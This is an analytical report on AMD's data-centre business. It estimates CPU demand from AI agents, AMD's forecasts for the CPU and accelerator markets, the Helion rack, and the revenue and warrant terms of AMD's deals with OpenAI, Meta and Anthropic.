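| 35% (*AgentCgroup*, upper end) | 154 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 65% (coding agent with H200) | 286 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 88% (chemistry, heavy molecules) | 833 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A ratio near one to one is plausible for coding agents only if tools take most of the time. If tools take 35% of the time, the CPUs already in a Helios rack could run the agents, provided the agents shared threads and the CPUs had little else to do.

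Long contexts reduce the number of CPUs needed per GPU. In the earlier example of a dense 70-billion-parameter model, an MI455X could serve only 17 requests at once with contexts of 128,000 tokens. The GPU would keep about a sixth as many agents busy, so one CPU could support around seven GPUs instead of 1.2. Operators may also have spare CPU capacity. Adiletta and colleagues review research that found both CPUs and GPUs in agent servers are partly idle between short bursts of heavy use.

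### From $60 billion to over $200 billion

AMD has repeatedly raised its forecast for server CPU sales in 2030. The table shows the 2025 market size implied by each forecast and its growth rate.

| Date | Sales in 2030 | Growth per year | Implied sales in 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $60 billion | 18% | $26 billion | Early signs of demand from agents |
| Spring 2026 | Over $120 billion | Over 35% | $27 billion | Businesses adopted agents quickly from January to March |
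| July 2026 | Over $200 billion | Not stated | – | Agents need CPUs with many cores |
| October 2026 | Over $200 billion | About 50% | $26 billion | Strong demand for CPUs overall, driven by agents |

The first two rows come from Hu and Zafar, the July row from Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), and the October row from 张. Su said in October that AMD had raised the forecast three times in nine months. The third increase may be a step to $100 billion that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya mentioned in his interview with Hu.

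All the forecasts start from about the same market in 2025, so the whole revision comes from faster expected growth. In June, Hu put general-purpose servers at $25–30 billion in 2025, which is roughly the entire market that year. If that part grows 8% a year, it will reach about $40 billion in 2030. The other $160 billion would have to come from host processors and agent servers, which make up almost none of the 2025 figure.

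The forecast of $160 billion in CPU sales could be met with fewer than one CPU per accelerator if each CPU sold for more. AMD expects accelerator sales of about $1.5 trillion in 2030, or 37.5 million accelerators at an assumed $40,000 each. With one CPU per accelerator, each CPU would have to cost about $4,300, within the $3,000–5,000 that Arya said makers of rival Arm-based CPUs were discussing. With one CPU for every four accelerators, as in Helios, each CPU would have to cost about $17,000. AMD expects average CPU prices to rise because agents need chips with more cores, so the outcome could lie between these two cases.

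Recent sales support the direction of the forecast. AMD's server CPU revenue grew by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and the company expected growth of more than 70% in the second. Hu said two-thirds of this growth came from selling more chips and the rest from higher prices. But two strong quarters are weak evidence that growth of 50% a year can last until 2030.

Others have made similar forecasts. The bank UBS expected $170 billion by 2030, according to Zafar, and Arya said in June that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suggested up to $200 billion. Nvidia also sells server CPUs, so it has a commercial interest in a high forecast, as AMD does.

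### The Helion rack

AMD announced Helion on 12 October. Like Helios, it is a design that other companies build and sell. It uses a standard 21-inch open rack, while Helios needs one about twice as wide, according to *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (Killian, 2026). *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) gives AMD's description of two example versions.

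The CPU-only version is for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. It runs agents' code and tools and connects to separate racks that run the models. Its 32,768 cores require 128 of the 256-core chips, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* identifies as the EPYC 9996.

With 1.5 threads per agent, this version could hold about 43,700 agents. If tools take up 65% of the agents' time, one Helion rack could support two or three Helios racks. But at 12 GB each, those agents would need 524 TB of memory, or about 4 TB per CPU. The rack could therefore run out of memory before it runs out of cores, and memory has been scarce and expensive in 2026.

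The all-in-one version is for companies that want to run agents and models in the same rack. It combines CPUs with MI350P cards, AMD's GPUs for ordinary servers. 张 reports that Su gave a maximum of 32 GPUs, but Thomas and ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) both give 16. Even 16 cards have 2.3 TB of memory. That is more than four times what a trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits per parameter, though KV caches would use some of the rest.

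A "token router" in the rack sends each request to an open-weight model on the rack's GPUs or to a frontier model in the cloud.

Helion comes in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that AMD's slides give no figures for power or cooling, so it is hard to judge which data centres could take a full rack. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo have published statements of support.

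AMD planned for partners to offer Helion in November 2026, and 张 gives the date as 26 November. According to the Tom's Hardware headline, it ships next year. Both could be right if customers can order racks before partners deliver them. AMD plans to give the specification to the OCP so other companies can develop it further.

Analysts told Thomas that separating agents from models could make better use of accelerators, but that the extra network traffic might complicate installation and reduce the savings. Messages between agents and models add very little traffic. A context of 48,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes of text. If all 43,700 agents sent that much every 17 seconds, the total would be about 4 gigabits a second, or about 0.004% of the 102 terabits a second that AMD lists for Helion. The files, databases and containers that the tools use are more likely to cause any network problem.

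### Helion against Nvidia's CPU racks

Su said Helion has 40% more cores than a competing rack, which implies about 23,400 cores for the competitor. Nvidia's newest server CPU, Vera, has 88 cores, according to NAND Research, so a rack of 256 Veras would have 22,528. That is roughly consistent with Su's comparison, though Helion would have 45% more cores than such a rack.

Helion's extra cores may not let it do 45% more work. Each Vera has 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 13.6 GB/s per core, and a 256-core Venice would need 3.5 TB/s to match that per-core figure. This could matter when many agents share a server. Adiletta and colleagues found that slower shared parts of the CPU, such as its cache, hardly affected a single agent but slowed several running together. They also cite a test in which eight coding agents ran 22% slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had its own 16.

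Power could matter more than the number of cores in a rack. Each Vera CPU uses 250 to 450 watts, so 256 of them would draw 64–115 kilowatts, not counting other parts. Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, said in June that customers care about how many agents they can run per rack or per megawatt. Helion's lead in cores helps customers who are short of floor space, but those short of power need to know how much work each system does per watt.

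AMD's CPUs have an advantage over Vera in software compatibility. Like Intel's, they use the x86 instruction set, for which most business software was written, while Vera uses Arm. A company whose agents test its existing x86 programs will want to run those tests on x86 chips. The difference matters less for agents that search the web or write new programs.

### Do CPUs take money from GPUs?

Some investors worry that companies will buy fewer GPUs to pay for more CPUs. According to Zafar, Su answered that demand for CPUs is "largely additive". Accelerators still have to run the models, and agents create extra work for CPUs. But she also said CPUs will make up a larger percentage of each gigawatt of computing that customers install. When a data centre's power is fixed, that leaves less power for accelerators.

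The effect depends on each chip's power use and price. Suppose a GPU uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and costs $40,000, while a CPU uses 0.5 kilowatts. The table shows what happens if an operator moves from one CPU for every four GPUs to one for every GPU.

| What is fixed | Price of a CPU | Fall in the number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Any | 15% |
| Budget | $4,000 | 7% |
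| Budget | $15,000 | 20% |

Across the whole market, the possible loss is smaller. AMD's forecast for the CPU market in 2030 has risen by about $140 billion since November 2025. Even if all of that came out of accelerator budgets, it would be 9% of the $1.5 trillion AMD expects for accelerators. AMD would probably gain from such a shift, because its market share is much higher in CPUs than in accelerators.

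Extra CPUs can also make GPUs more productive. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, doubling the number of coding requests from 64 to 128 on the H200 system nearly doubled the average time spent running tools but increased the time spent running the model by only 6%. The overloaded CPUs left the GPU with less to do. If slow tools leave a GPU idle a fifth of the time, adding enough CPUs to eliminate that idle time would raise its output by 25%. A customer with growing demand could then serve more users, while one with a fixed amount of work could buy fewer GPUs.

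Agents also start work that needs GPUs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that coding agents accounted for 29.1% of CPU core-hours and 42.7% of GPU-hours in its comparison of agent and human use on a research cluster. This supports Su's view, although a scientific cluster is very different from a company's data centre.

Sales figures can't settle the question yet. Hu said in June that demand was rising for both CPUs and GPUs and that supply was tight. When suppliers can sell every chip they make, higher CPU sales don't have to reduce GPU sales. The two may compete most clearly for manufacturing capacity, because both Venice and the MI455X use the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's chips. AMD says it secured supply early, but if it runs short, it will have to choose which of the two to make.

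## What would a larger inference share be worth to AMD?

A larger inference share would be worth fairly little to AMD by itself. AMD sells the same GPUs for training and inference, so the split affects its sales only if AMD wins a larger share of one than of the other. Suppose it wins 10% of inference spending and 4% of training spending in a $1.5 trillion market. Moving inference from 50% to 60% of spending would then raise AMD's yearly revenue from $105 billion to $114 billion. A market 10% smaller than AMD forecasts would cancel that gain.

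### The forecast in dollars

In its July slides, AMD put accelerator sales by all suppliers at about $200 billion in 2025 and $1.4 trillion in 2030. Su's October figure of nearly $1.5 trillion for 2030 implies growth of about 50% a year from 2025. The table assumes inference was half of spending in 2025, or $100 billion, and shows what different inference shares would mean in 2030.

| Inference share in 2030 | Inference spending | Growth per year | Training spending | Growth per year |
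|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $750 billion | 50% | $750 billion | 50% |
| 60% | $900 billion | 55% | $600 billion | 43% |
| 70% | $1,050 billion | 60% | $450 billion | 35% |
| 80% | $1,200 billion | 64% | $300 billion | 25% |

Training and inference spending both grow substantially in every row. Even if inference takes 80%, training spending triples in five years. The lower rows may be closer to what AMD expects, since it already puts inference at 60% of demand in 2026.

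The size of the accelerator market matters more than inference's share of it. Inference spending would be $750 billion if inference were 50% of a $1.5 trillion market or 60% of a $1.25 trillion market. Reaching $1.5 trillion would take growth of 50% a year, and reaching $1.25 trillion would take 44%. Growth six points lower would therefore cancel out a ten-point rise in inference's share, and AMD's past forecasts have been off by more than six points.

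### How the forecast grew

Su's forecasts for accelerators have risen tenfold since June 2023, but the three most recent are also for later years. The last column below shows what each forecast implies for 2027, assuming steady growth.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Growth per year | Implied market in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | Over 50% | $150 billion |
| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | Over 70% | $400 billion |
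| June 2025 | $500 billion in 2028 | Over 60% | About $310 billion |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | Over 45% | About $440 billion |
| October 2026 | Nearly $1.5 trillion in 2030 | About 50% | About $450 billion |

The forecast for 2027 has hardly changed since December 2023. Most of the rise from $400 billion to $1.5 trillion comes from looking three years further ahead and assuming that rapid growth continues.

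AMD's forecasting record is fairly good so far, and its forecasts have erred low. Its December 2023 forecast started from $45 billion in 2023, which at 70% annual growth gives $130 billion in 2025. AMD now puts the 2025 market at about $200 billion. But part of the difference may come from a wider definition. S&P Global (2026) describes the 2030 figure as the market for AI accelerators and systems, and a complete rack costs more than the GPUs in it.

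AMD's totals for all computing are even harder to compare. In November 2025, AMD presented a strategy for a $1 trillion compute market. The July figure of about $2 trillion, up from $365 billion in 2025, also includes chips for PCs and embedded devices.

Higher prices could also account for some of the growth, since the market is measured in dollars. Morgan reports that prices of GPUs, CPUs, memory and network chips are rising because demand exceeds supply.

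Deloitte's 2026 sales forecasts for general-purpose AI chips and inference chips add up to at least $250 billion. Growth of 50% from AMD's base gives $300 billion. The two figures are reasonably close, which offers some support for the near term but is weak evidence for a market five times as large in 2030.

Accelerator sales of $1.5 trillion would be more than ten times Meta's expected capital spending for 2026, which is $135–145 billion according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. Meta's budget also has to cover buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

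### How the split affects AMD's revenue

AMD's accelerator revenue depends on the size of the market and on how much of each part it wins:

revenue = M × [x·a + (1 − x)·b]

Here M is total accelerator spending, x is inference's share of it, and a and b are AMD's shares of inference and training spending. AMD publishes neither a nor b, so the values below are illustrative. All three cases use M = $1.5 trillion and give AMD the same revenue when inference is half of the market.

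| AMD's share of inference and training | Revenue at x = 50% | Revenue at x = 60% | Revenue at x = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 4% | $105 billion | $114 billion | $132 billion |
| 7% and 7% | $105 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| 5% and 9% | $105 billion | $99 billion | $87 billion |

If AMD does equally well in training and inference, the split between them makes no difference to it. In the first row, each ten-point rise in inference's share adds $9 billion. AMD would gain the same amount by winning one more percentage point of inference spending when inference is 60% of the market. How well Helios competes therefore matters much more to AMD than whether inference is 55% or 65% of the market.

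The first row is more likely than the third for now, because public tests show AMD closest to Nvidia in inference. The third could become realistic if specialised chips take over much of inference while training stays on general-purpose GPUs. AMD's customers use its hardware for both training and inference. Meta already trains models and runs its recommendation systems on Instinct GPUs (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the company would optimise its AMD capacity "for training and serving Claude".

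AMD's data centre business made 34 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an extra $9 billion of revenue would bring about $3 billion in operating profit. The margin on accelerators may be lower. AMD expects its overall gross margin to slip from 56% to 55% in the fourth quarter, when Helios sales are due to rise sharply.

### AMD's sales and market share today

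AMD's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $34.6 billion (AMD, 2026), about a third of $105 billion. The table shows its latest results, for the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026, from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

| Business | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $8.55 billion | +97% | $2.88 billion |
| PCs and gaming | $3.72 billion | −8% | $0.57 billion |
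| Embedded chips | $1.11 billion | +29% | $0.45 billion |

AMD said on its earnings call that it expects data centre AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Accelerators must therefore have brought in less than half of the $8.55 billion in the third quarter, or under $4.3 billion. If the whole market is worth $300 billion in 2026, or $75 billion a quarter, AMD's share was below 6%.

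AMD's CPU sales also grew faster than its accelerator sales. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. The data centre business as a whole grew by 97%, so accelerator sales must have grown by less. In the quarter before Su's October speech, AMD was benefiting from agents more through its CPUs than its GPUs.

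*AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, while Intel expects $15–16 billion. If revenue from AMD's other businesses stays at $4.8 billion, its data centre business will bring in about $12 billion, slightly more than half of it from accelerators.

For 2027, Su expects AMD's revenue to grow by more than 80%, server CPU revenue to double and accelerator revenue to grow faster still. She also expects data centres to provide over 80% of the total. These targets give a rough estimate of accelerator sales:

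1. AMD's revenue in 2026 should be about $52 billion, if the first quarter matched the $10.3 billion of the quarter before.
2. Growth of 80% would bring it to $94 billion in 2027, with about $75 billion from data centres.
3. Server CPUs bring in at least $17 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Doubling that gives $34 billion.
4. About $40 billion is left for accelerators.

That would be 9% of a $450 billion market, so AMD's guidance implies that its share will rise by at least half in little more than a year. If AMD then held 9% until 2030, its accelerator revenue that year would be about $135 billion, more than in any of the illustrative cases. The estimate is rough, particularly the third step, but it shows that AMD is counting on a larger share as well as a growing market.

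### Fourteen gigawatts of commitments

AMD's largest agreements state how much electrical power the GPUs will draw but not the price customers will pay. AMD announced the terms for OpenAI (AMD, 2025), Meta (AMD, 2026) and Anthropic (AMD). The terms of the investment in Meta come from Dina.

| Customer | Capacity | First gigawatt | Shares and investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | From the second half of 2026 | OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares |
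| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | Shipments from the second half of 2026 | Meta can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares; AMD is investing $1 billion in Meta |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | From the first half of 2027 | AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

Neither price nor revenue per gigawatt is public. With the earlier assumptions of 2 kilowatts and $40,000 per GPU, a gigawatt would power 500,000 GPUs and bring in $20 billion. That revenue figure is probably too high. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, expected "tens of billions of dollars" from OpenAI's six gigawatts, which suggests less than $17 billion per gigawatt. Kovar reports that customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD hardware in 2027. If that brings in the $40 billion estimated above, a gigawatt is worth about $13 billion.

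At $13 billion per gigawatt, all 14 gigawatts would be worth about $180 billion, or $36 billion a year over five years. That is about a third of the $105 billion in the illustrative cases. To reach that level by 2030, AMD would need much larger orders from these customers, or many new customers. Meta's and Anthropic's figures are also maximums.

OpenAI and Meta hold warrants, which give them the right to buy AMD shares at a set price. The first part of each warrant becomes available with the first gigawatt, and the rest as purchases rise to six gigawatts, provided that AMD's share price reaches certain targets. OpenAI and Meta must also meet technical and commercial milestones.

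The warrants could be a very expensive way to win these customers. Dividing AMD's quarterly profit by its earnings per share gives about 1.66 billion shares, so each warrant covers nearly 10% of the company. If both vest in full, existing shareholders' stake would shrink by about 16%. If the customers pay almost nothing for the shares, each warrant is worth $16 billion for every $100 in AMD's share price. At $300 a share, that is $48 billion, or 40–60% of the cost of six gigawatts at $13–20 billion per gigawatt.

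AMD's shareholders bear this cost through dilution, not a cash payment. 东方财富网 reports that the warrants caused large accounting adjustments to AMD's official profit but did not affect its adjusted profit or free cash flow. An investor who looks only at the adjusted figures would miss much of the cost.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* points out that the Anthropic agreement works the other way, because AMD is buying a stake in its customer. The $5 billion investment would cover 13–19% of the price of two gigawatts, using the same price range. AMD gets Anthropic shares in return, so this is not simply a discount. But if demand for AI falls, AMD could sell less to Anthropic and lose money on its investment at the same time. The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (2026) compares the deal to Nvidia's investments in companies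 that use its chips.

### Custom chips and scarce parts

AMD's three large customers also have other sources of accelerators. Anthropic has arranged for 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and its largest compute deal is with Google and Broadcom, The Next Web reports. OpenAI is preparing its first custom accelerators. AMD will still earn something from those systems by supplying their host CPUs, but a host CPU costs far less than the accelerators it manages.

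In the formula, AMD loses the most revenue to custom chips if they take inference work. With inference at 60% of the market, a fall in AMD's share of inference spending from 10% to 8% would cut its revenue from $114 billion to $96 billion. That $18 billion loss is twice what AMD gains when inference rises from 50% to 60% of the market.

AMD is responding to this risk by designing a custom GPU with Meta and buying Taalas, which makes specialised chips for fast inference. AMD expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026 and plans to use Taalas's technology across its products. The purchase would give AMD something to sell if customers move inference away from GPUs, but Taalas has yet to show that it can supply chips at anywhere near the scale of Helios.

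For now, supply limits AMD's sales more than the split between inference and training does. On the November call, AMD said demand exceeded supply and that it was working with suppliers to get more wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging. If AMD can sell every GPU it makes, its revenue doesn't depend on whether customers use them for inference or training. A larger inference share would help AMD only once it has GPUs to spare, or if customers would pay more for its GPUs.

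The memory shortage makes HBM more expensive, which raises the cost of each GPU, and AMD's MI455X has 50% more HBM than Nvidia's Rubin. The shortage also makes PCs more expensive, and AMD is planning for a double-digit fall in PC shipments in 2027.

Securing parts in advance also uses cash. AMD's inventory reached $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, and its free cash flow fell by almost two thirds from a year earlier. S&P Global reported in August that analysts had cut their estimates of AMD's free cash flow for that quarter by 47% and more than doubled their estimates of its capital spending.

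### Can the customers pay?

AI spending now depends heavily on outside money, including at Meta. Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. In October it announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, including the $1 billion from AMD and $3 billion from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much less than Meta and also rely on investors.

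Part of Meta's new capacity is for Muse, a personal agent launched in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks, and a quarter of them use it every day. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Muse's need for computing power was one reason it had not launched worldwide. But 孙 reports that Meta expects to cut the compute needed per unit of service to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. Use of Muse would then have to grow more than tenfold to require the same number of chips.

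Revenue from AI eventually has to cover the cost of the accelerators in AMD's forecast. If sales grow by 50% a year, customers will buy about $3.9 trillion of accelerators from 2026 to 2030. Spread over five years of use, these would cost about $780 billion in 2030, not counting power, buildings and staff. Exponential View estimated that spending on generative AI was $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $120 billion a year. That spending would have to grow by more than 50% a year to reach $780 billion in 2030.

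Advertising revenue would lower this requirement, because Meta and Google use many of their accelerators to choose posts and advertisements, and Exponential View's figure excludes that revenue. The calculation shows that the forecast depends on AI revenue growing about as fast as chip sales for several years, but it does not show that the forecast is too high.

On the November call, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the 3 gigawatts planned in 2027. In the reply Kovar quotes, Su said AMD had good visibility into land, power and data centre infrastructure and knew where the GPUs were going, but she did not directly address financing.

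### The fall in chip shares

金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026) reports that before AMD announced its results on 3 November, investors had grown more concerned about returns on AI infrastructure, whether large technology companies could sustain their spending, and the high valuations of chip companies. AMD's shares rose by more than 9% at one point in after-hours trading that day.

Dina reports that this rise followed a week of selling in AI chip shares. Intel's fourth-quarter forecast had already caused the steepest fall in its shares in decades.

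AMD raised its 2027 forecast when it announced its results, and falling share prices are not evidence that customers are using less AI. But they can reduce AMD's sales later by making it more expensive for customers to raise money. In late October, investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta offered, but Meta plans to sell another $60 billion of shares from early 2027. If its share price is lower by then, it will have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, or build less. A fall in AMD's own share price would make the warrants cheaper for its shareholders, but would give OpenAI and Meta less reason to buy all six gigawatts.
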